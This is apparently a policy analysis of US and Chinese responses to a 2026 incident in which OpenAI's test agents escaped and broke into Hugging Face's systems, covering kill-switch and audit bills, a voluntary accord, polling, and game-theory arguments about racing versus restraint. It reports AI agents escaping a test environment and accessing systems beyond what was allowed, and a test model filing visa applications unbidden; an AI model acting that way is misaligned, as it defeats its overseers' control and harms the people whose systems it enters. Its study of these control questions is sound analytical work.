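| July 27 | Nvidia's alliance | Defenders lack open tools | Shared security software |
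| July 28 | Lab employees | AI research may speed up beyond control | International tools for slowing down |
| July 31 | Public Citizen and others | Voluntary safeguards failed | Investigation and binding law |
| July 31 | Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | OpenAI lost control and didn't notice | A briefing |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon | Self-improving AI | Resigned in protest |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei | A stronger swarm could be catastrophic | Outside evaluators, then a coordinated slowdown |
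| September 13 | Donald Trump | China could take the lead | Stay ahead, with some guardrails |

Nobody in the table used the break-in to call for an AGI Manhattan Project. Someone less prominent may have done so, but it was not one of the main responses. Sacks and Trump came closest, but neither asked for a government program. Sacks wanted the government to interfere less, and Trump wanted to keep a lead that private companies had already built.

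The absence of calls for a crash program in the two months after the break-in counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that officials who have heard enough about an AGI Manhattan Project will propose one after any frightening accident. The facts of the incident probably explain much of this absence. Because the escape was from an American laboratory, supporters of a crash program have no rival to point to, and the companies they would have to pay look unreliable. Two months is too short to be conclusive, though, because a crash program can come years after a shock, as Apollo did.

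The evidence better supports the milder claim that frames decide which lesson people draw. Casar, Delangue, Sacks and Public Citizen all responded with remedies they already favored. The pattern is striking even though reporters tend to call people whose views they know, which makes opinion look more fixed than it is.

A few people did change their views, and those who said so became more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, had thought it was too early to force a slowdown, but after the break-in he wrote that OpenAI might need to stop and fix its models. Amodei asked for the means to slow down in July and for an actual slowdown in September. Both had worried for years about losing control of AI, so the break-in strengthened a belief they already had. Sacks, who started with the opposite view, was still arguing in September that the government should not slow the companies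 down.

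## What the US government did after the break-in, and what voters wanted

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a bill that would let federal officials shut down a dangerous AI model. In September President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, but within three weeks he had persuaded six companies to sign a safety pledge and had created a task force to keep the United States in the lead. Officials often talked about winning while taking small steps toward control, so their actions show how the break-in affected policy better than their statements do.

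### Bills to shut down or audit a model

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Under the bill, officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. The runaway agent did something its developer had not intended, but lawyers could dispute whether a two-day outage at one firm endangered the economy.

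The bill puts the control reading into law by giving officials the power to order a shutdown, which California's SB 53 does not give the state. But officials can only send that order if they know whose model it is, and for five days in July Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. An order to one company also does not shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

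Six House members from both parties instead proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security. Audits could find a weak test environment before an agent escaped from it, whereas a kill switch is useful only after the escape.

Two days is little time to write a bill, so some of the drafting had probably started before OpenAI's admission. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that companies submit their strongest models to the National Security Agency for testing, and he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such tests. In Kingdon's terms, the break-in opened a policy window, and this time people with plans for caution were among the first to use it.

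Neither House bill seems to have become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of business leaders was still calling for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 expires and has to be reintroduced.

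Interest did not fade, however. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. A pseudonymous observer whom thezvi quotes thought every senator there wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. The senators worried about falling behind China but thought the US had to stop rogue AI even if that meant moving more slowly. One argued that there was no real race, because China's government would never let such systems run loose and so would also stop. Another thought China did not care about human life. The observer was delighted by the hearing and may have described it too generously, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than the rest. Still, the account is evidence that politicians could know the race argument well and not treat it as decisive.

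By late November more than two dozen House members of both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three leaders. They planned to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what had happened. This could help in the first days after an accident, when wrongly assigning blame can do lasting damage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

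### What Congress did about China

Measures aimed at China could move faster as part of the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. In November, members of both parties tried to add stricter export controls on AI chips to the bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The kill-switch and audit bills lacked comparable support from both parties' leaders.

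The push grew out of a scandal over suspected Chinese spying at the chipmaker Nvidia and reports that the Commerce Department had approved sales to companies with links to China's military. It had little to do with the break-in. It resembles the DeepSeek episode, in which a shock that did involve China strengthened existing demand for export controls.

The investigation behind the House Republican chairmen's November report on Chinese open-weight models also began before the break-in. The House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party opened it in April 2026, three months earlier. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor to find out why American firms were adopting Chinese models.

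The chairmen did discuss AI cyberattacks, but as a danger from China. They reported that the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company that also made the model Hugging Face used to defend itself, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because anyone can download Zhipu's model, a user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also described break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

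The American alternative that the chairmen wanted would make businesses less dependent on China and give them less reason to fear that Beijing had influenced the model's behavior. But criminals could remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily. The chairmen treated a dangerous capability in a rival's model as a reason for the US to have its own, as the race reading would predict. The facts supported that conclusion better here than in the break-in, because the models really were Chinese and the main concern was misuse.

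### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

In his "hoax" posts of September 14, Trump treated the alarm about AI as he had treated earlier controversies, as a trick to damage him, more than as part of a race with China. He compared it to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia and to his two impeachments, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Trump regards all of these as attacks by his political enemies, and none has anything to do with China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

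Trump was milder when he spoke by telephone to a technology conference the same day. He repeated that whoever wins AI wins, but added that "we have to be a little bit careful," as long as this did not mean stopping an industry, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Speaker Johnson then told reporters that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson's claim is much narrower than Trump's, and a person could accept it and still want an audit law.

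On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It commits them to "four layers of controls and audits," including their own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and called the accord "morally binding," though it appears to have no legal force.

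Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," which leaves room for something stricter. Those involved already disagreed about what the accord meant. Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety under Trump's leadership.

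The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when administration officials met the companies again. Each company was to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also agreed to announce how they would keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a description that fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. An independent committee of each company's board would aim to review compliance by January 31, 2027.

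The accord differs from the House audit bill mainly in who chooses and checks the auditors. Under the accord, a company hires its own and could pick a lenient one. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for that work and punishes fraud. The accord might still have an indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, and a broken public promise about safety could count as deception. Nobody had tested whether the FTC could apply this power to the accord by early December.

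### A safety response with a race purpose

Five days after the companies signed, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force was to coordinate the government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

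The task force would probably not have existed in October without the summer's incidents and the alarm that followed, but its stated purpose came from what Trump had been saying all along. A month before the midterm elections, he needed a visible response to the alarm, though he had just called it a hoax and rejected regulation. A task force for staying ahead let him respond without admitting that the critics were right. This explanation is an inference from the timing, but it fits what Boin and colleagues found about leaders who use a crisis to defend their existing policies.

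Clayton gave the fullest argument for the purpose, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He added that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them.

This is right for some risks. If China had much better AI for cyberattacks, the United States would be in more danger, and a strong American model would help its defenders. But being first can increase the risk of losing control, because the country with the most advanced system is the first to find out whether anyone can control it. OpenAI was among the leaders in July, and its tests included a model stronger than any it had released. Its position did not prevent the accident and may have contributed to it, since a weaker model would have been less likely to get out.

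Clayton's mention of unknown risks makes the argument hard to test, because nobody can say whether being first reduces an unidentified risk. Kuiken's assumption about Chinese surprises had the same problem.

A better argument is that the leader learns about new dangers early, has the most influence over safety standards, and has the time to slow down that Amodei wanted. Clayton came somewhat closer to this argument in an October interview with CNBC, when he said "we have to lead and lead responsibly," according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Yet he also listed Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors to stay ahead of. With so many rivals, it is hard to say how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down for safety.

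The force's charter deals more with control. The force is to examine whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report is also to cover standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

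At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force commissioned a study of AI risks covering cybersecurity, biological threats, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who had argued after the break-in for fewer limits on American models, would lead the study. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

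The leaders nevertheless warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its first practical problem was therefore an American system doing something its makers had not intended, and China had no part in it.

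The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. Trump's chief of staff can then extend the force's work or hand it to another agency, according to Politico's account of the charter, cited in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. That decision might matter more than the force's creation, since the government created NASA after Sputnik and NASA later ran a much larger program.

None of this is close to what the Commission asked for in 2024. The administration disclosed no budget for the force, gave it no contracts to sign, and did not set a goal of acquiring AGI. Talk of a race was not enough to produce a Manhattan Project, even though officials who could have helped start one were already involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who can approve a DX rating, is a member of the force. Michael, whose Pentagon office manages research, got the job of designing a system for companies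 to report breaches and hacks.

Other parts of the government weighed the two purposes differently. The Justice Department set up a task force in October to protect American leadership in AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the founding memorandum lists threats from misuse by foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies that break the law. A system that escapes without anyone directing it does not fit easily into any of these categories. According to thezvi, the FTC investigated OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and loss of control, but also said it did not want to get in the way of American dominance.

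### Joint guardrails with Xi

If the US government had based every decision on the view that AI was a race, an agreement with China to restrain AI would have been the least likely result. Trump at first seemed unable to decide. In late September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But on September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on governing the technology (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

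By November 20 Trump had changed his position. After meeting Xi in China, he told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for super intelligence. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had previously called the danger a hoax and argued that regulation would help China, but guardrails that bind both countries need not make either one fall behind.

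Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The trip had produced few concrete results, so he had a reason to present a vague understanding as an achievement. He was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on one point. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders had agreed that a person should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent insisted that this would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

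That position is consistent, since the hotline and the test ban did not end the Cold War arms race either. But a rule about military decisions would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own test. The joint guardrails would not address the problem that arose in July unless they also covered how companies develop and test their models.

### What voters said when pollsters mentioned China

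Voters seem to have been less swayed than officials by the race with China. After Coxon's resignation, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China. He also found that 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that 80 percent expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. thezvi, which quotes these results, gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions.

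"Immediate government action" could mean an audit law, a ban on self-improving AI, help for laid-off workers or even a government AGI program, so a person who wanted a Manhattan Project could truthfully say yes. The result shows that mentioning China did not eliminate support for doing something about AI, but it doesn't show what voters wanted the government to do.

It also doesn't show how much the mention of China changed people's minds. To measure that, a pollster would randomly split the sample, tell only one half about the risk from China, and ask both halves the same question. Shor's description is consistent with either a large effect or almost none. Suppose 80 percent of those who weren't told about the risk wanted action, compared with 65 percent of those who were. The message would then have lowered support by 15 percentage points, while still leaving a clear majority. If the figures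 were 80 and 79 percent, it would have had almost no effect.

A separate national poll found that nearly 8 in 10 Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. This is closer to the question that divides the two readings, but the exact figure deserves little weight because thezvi relays it from a social media post that does not name the pollster. Even if the figure is right, respondents may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than runaway agents.

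Data centers strongly influenced the public's mood. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of respondents opposed building them in their own communities, according to The New Republic. People who dislike the noise and higher power bills may want less AI without having an opinion about whether humans can control it. Their opposition is still awkward for supporters of a crash program, which would need many more data centers.

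Voters can also hold a strong opinion for a long time without voting against politicians who ignore it. Shor said AI ranked 22nd out of 39 among voters' concerns, about level with crime, even after interest had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year.

In the November midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, though they think it is unclear what form this will take.

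The exit poll is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because the question combined AI with data centers and did not ask whether voters wanted AI slowed down. Voters also had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. The election did give Democrats control of the committees. They promised to investigate AI companies' safety incidents, Nvidia and chip exports, so the new Congress will pursue both control of AI and competition with China. Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a safety bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him.

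### How much the frames explain

The table gives a judgment of which reading did better in each place by early December, along with the main explanation other than frames.

| Where | Which reading did better | Main evidence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches by the administration | Race | "Whoever wins AI wins"; Clayton on being first | Trump's dislike of regulation and his stake in AI's success |
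| Executive action | Control, in a weak and mostly voluntary form | Audits, incident reporting, FTC investigation | The incidents themselves and the coming election |
| Congress | Control in new AI safety bills, race in chip policy | Kill-switch and audit bills; chip controls in the defense bill | Each followed a different event |
| Voters | Caution, though not always about control | Support for action despite the risk from China | Jobs, power bills and data centers |

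The race frame is most useful for explaining the administration's speeches, but other motives could explain them too. Trump's allies drafted plans in 2024 to cut AI regulation, and he also dismissed warnings about climate change as a hoax, so he might have rejected new rules even if China had no AI companies. According to The New Republic, he had also invested millions of dollars in technology companies. Winning the race may have been his reason for opposing regulation, or only the most respectable argument against it. Private notes from the September meetings could help settle this in a way that public statements can't.

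Responses to the break-in only partly followed party lines. Republican leaders defended Trump, but Moran, also a Republican, sponsored the kill-switch bill, and Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, used a slide about Hugging Face at the Senate hearing. The parties may divide more sharply once Democrats control Congress and have to decide how strict a law should be.

Industry influence is harder to judge because the companies wanted different things. Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had described the risks of AI as overblown, signed the same accord as Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump gave the companies self-regulation that all six could accept, but refused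 the stronger measures some had requested. The industry's more optimistic members got most of what they wanted, but Trump doesn't seem to have simply done what the industry as a whole wanted.

The break-in clearly influenced policy. Without it, there would probably have been no clause about models getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and no bill about a loss-of-control scenario two days after OpenAI's admission. Although officials talked constantly about China, they responded to an American accident mainly with audits and reporting.

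Framing AI as a race seems to have mattered most in limiting how strict those measures could be. Even people who wanted more oversight promised to protect America's lead. The new House caucus did so, as did Baird (2026) in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, which called for independent reviewers inside AI companies, government safety reviews and agreements with China. In the earlier shocks, existing ideas influenced which policies officials chose more than how far those policies went. After the break-in, the policies followed from the event itself, and opponents could readily cite the fear of falling behind China to argue against making them compulsory.

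## Whether treating AGI as a national security matter must lead to racing

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, thinks the United States will be safer if it gets the most advanced AI first. Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the government needs time to deal with the threats from AI, and that companies may have to delay the release of stronger models. Clayton and Gibbons both treat advanced AI as a national security matter, so treating it that way doesn't by itself determine whether a country should race. But it might push most officials toward racing. In that case, people who call a runaway agent a national security problem, hoping someone will take it seriously, could be helping to start the race they fear.

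### Why a security frame might lead to a race

National security usually means the security of one nation, and Nathan Sears's work suggests that protecting the nation tends to crowd out protecting humanity.

Secrecy comes next, because a government that expects a rival to steal its most important weapon will hide the work. Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy would make public debate harder and keep American and Chinese researchers from working together on safety. It would also silence insiders, as wartime secrecy did to atomic scientists who objected, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through Army channels and never reached President Truman.

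In 2026, by contrast, more than 1,200 employees could publish a statement about their companies, and Jacob Coxon could resign with a public warning. Outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in because both companies disclosed it and OpenAI let investigators in. If the agents had escaped from a classified laboratory, an employee who revealed it might have gone to prison.

Treating AGI as a national security matter can also push safety objections aside. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that comparing AI to nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

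The historian Adam Tooze (2026) points out in *Against historic normalization* that comparisons with the arms race also tend to reassure people, because everyone who makes them knows that governments managed that race and that the West "won the Cold War." An official with that ending in mind may be too relaxed about starting another race. But other parts of nuclear history are less comforting. Gibbons mentions that Albert Einstein later called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret.

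The Cold War provides exceptions to this tendency. Kennedy showed restraint over Cuba at the height of the rivalry. The United States also told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American officials still regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal enemy, but they did not want it to lose control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic gives every country a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI.

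Sharing would probably be harder with AI, because a method for getting a model to do what its developers want may also make the model more useful, whereas a better lock doesn't make a missile more accurate. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, raised a similar worry in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an October interview with 张 (2026). He feared that research into how models work might first be used to make them more capable. An American official could therefore see sharing safety research as helping China catch up.

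### What a government could do that companies can't

A government might be better than a company at guarding a dangerous model. Gibbons borrows the Pentagon's term "surety," which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control at all times. She argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same protection, though she isn't sure this is possible for products that companies want everyone to use. A state laboratory wouldn't have to sell anything, so it could keep its strongest model in a guarded building with no internet connection, where the model would be harder to steal and less likely to escape.

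Gibbons also compares the heads of AI companies to the president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Company heads make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, but they answer to investors. The president answers to voters, Congress can impeach the president, and officers can refuse an illegal order. This is a good argument for giving public officials the power to stop a model, but a weaker one for a secret government project, because voters and most members of Congress can't check a project they know little about. Gibbons herself asks for rules that bind every company.

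Aschenbrenner argued for a state project on the grounds that a large lead would leave time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that China would let the United States get that far without attacking, or that it would accept American terms afterwards. They add that the plan needs a government that wants to use its lead for safety, which they don't see in the Trump administration. The voluntary accord and the talks with Xi Jinping weaken this last objection a little, although neither obliges anyone to slow down.

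Security officials might also decide, as Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology has, that loss of control is itself the threat. That idea would be familiar to people who plan for pandemics and nuclear accidents. After the runaway agent's two-day outage, an officer who defends government networks might treat the agent as an intruder and ask how to keep out the next one, without caring much who built it. An office that tracks China would ask different questions, so the government's response depends a good deal on who gets the report.

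### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

One of the sharpest arguments against racing accepts the assumptions used to justify it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two such assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and the system would have to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent, since a country that can still retaliate can deter an attack. The other assumption is that governments recognize this advantage and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be disastrous.

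Consider war. If China's leaders understand that an American superintelligence could disarm them, they have a strong reason to stop it in time, by sabotaging or bombing the data centers and chip factories it needs. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China might not realize what superintelligence would mean. But then China has no reason to race, and the United States has nobody to beat.
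- The project might stay secret. But rivals could spot its data centers and power supplies, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might expect to win and so leave the American project alone. But then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the model, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

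If the same assumptions are true, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat its owner's army. The sudden improvement that makes it decisive would leave engineers little time to check whether the methods that controlled the last version still work, and a race would leave them even less. Katzke and Futerman say the risk is higher if the racers are right about the technology than if they are wrong, but they don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

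Even a system that obeyed its owners would endanger democracy. The few people who directed it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a coup would be much easier. People usually want the United States to win the race because China is a dictatorship, but a hurried, secret project might produce a dictatorship in America.

The argument about control is the most convincing, because supporters of racing can't easily reject it without also giving up their claim that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. The argument about war is less certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they say governments might still take the risk if an AI was visibly improving itself very rapidly. The political scientist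 James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to Aschenbrenner and anyone else who expects that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world. They accept that it doesn't apply to people who want only a general technological lead over China.

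### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off. Someone who favors racing might use that description to argue that a race is terrible but unavoidable.

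The table uses illustrative numbers to show the difference this makes. Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back, and higher numbers are better for the government making the choice. The last two columns give the values after both governments have learned from an accident that racing is more dangerous than they thought.

| Own choice | Before, if the other holds back | Before, if the other races | After, if the other holds back | After, if the other races |
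|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other government holds back, a simple measure of trust. Before the accident, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so holding back is better when *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 50 percent will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and holding back only 2. If both governments reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

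After the accident, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/3. The government that puts the chance at 50 percent now holds back, because holding back is still worth 2 and racing has fallen to 1.5. People hope a warning shot will have this effect. It works even if neither government trusts the other more than before or cares about humanity as a whole.

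The race reading can cancel the effect by lowering trust. Suppose officials respond to the accident by insisting that China will never slow down, and the government's estimate of the chance that China will hold back falls from 50 to 30 percent. Holding back is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.3, so the government races, even though it accepts that racing has become more dangerous. If Chinese leaders hear Americans promise to win, they may lower their own estimate and race too, and the Americans will conclude that they were right about China.

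Treating danger as proof of power is worse, because it raises the value officials place on winning. If the escape persuades them that racing alone is worth 4 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however much they trust China, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Katzke and Futerman and the advocates of a crash program is about this value. The advocates think an American superintelligence would be better than none, while Katzke and Futerman think it would probably be a catastrophe for Americans too.

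Katzke and Futerman's numbers are much more favorable to restraint. Two entries in the paper's payoff table seem to be reversed, because as printed, they make holding back the better choice whatever the other government does. With those entries swapped, holding back together is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the low threshold comes mostly from the 10, which an advocate of racing would dispute.

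In another, less comforting example from the paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. It would stop if an accident raised its estimate of the risk of losing control to 25 percent, but would start again if a frightening briefing then raised its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to 40 percent.

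Inspections could help by giving each side evidence about the other. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most AI, since building it would take enormous data centers and no economy would depend on it yet. They concede that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore last for years, which could be very valuable, but not forever.

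### Deterrence instead of a Manhattan Project

A government could also treat superintelligence as a security threat and use force to try to stop anyone from building it. This is close to the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang both had national security ties, since Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Wang's company worked for the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2025), the three warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

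*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control, which endangers everyone. In both cases, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that knows its rivals would cripple its bid for dominance has little reason to make one.

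In the example with two governments, a credible threat of sabotage would let each government hold back with less trust in the other. Suppose that before the accident, sabotage cuts the value of racing alone from 3 to 1 and raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1 and racing 2 − *p*, so the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/4. Treating AGI as a national security matter could produce restraint this way even if the two countries were not friendly.

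The numbers depend on sabotage working without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program. They also point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. One might then attack a harmless data center, or fail to notice a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, governments will threaten sabotage despite these problems, and the useful question is how to make the threats less likely to end in war.

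Accidents would be especially dangerous in such a standoff. If the runaway agent caused its two-day outage at a company that expected Chinese sabotage, managers would probably suspect China first, and the White House might retaliate before engineers found the cause. A real attack could also be mistaken for an accident. Miailhe wants the United States and China to start with shared ways to detect AI incidents and notify each other. The hotline served a similar purpose after the Cuban crisis, and these measures would help even if the two governments agreed on nothing else.

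### Whether China describes AI the same way

The case for racing is strongest if China would race regardless of what the United States did. Some American writers see a Chinese program already under way. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned from the original project, but the lessons it names, talent and steady research funding, are ordinary science policy in many countries. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

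Chinese writers do talk about competition. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li described AI as a field in which every major country was trying to take the lead in future development, and listed the tests on which Chinese models had beaten American ones. But the contest Zhou described is largely about models, electricity and industry, much like the general technology race that American politicians have in mind.

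Chinese officials also talk about losing control of AI. On September 15, after Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control," according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). China had released the third version of its AI safety framework the day before. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers the Americans described.

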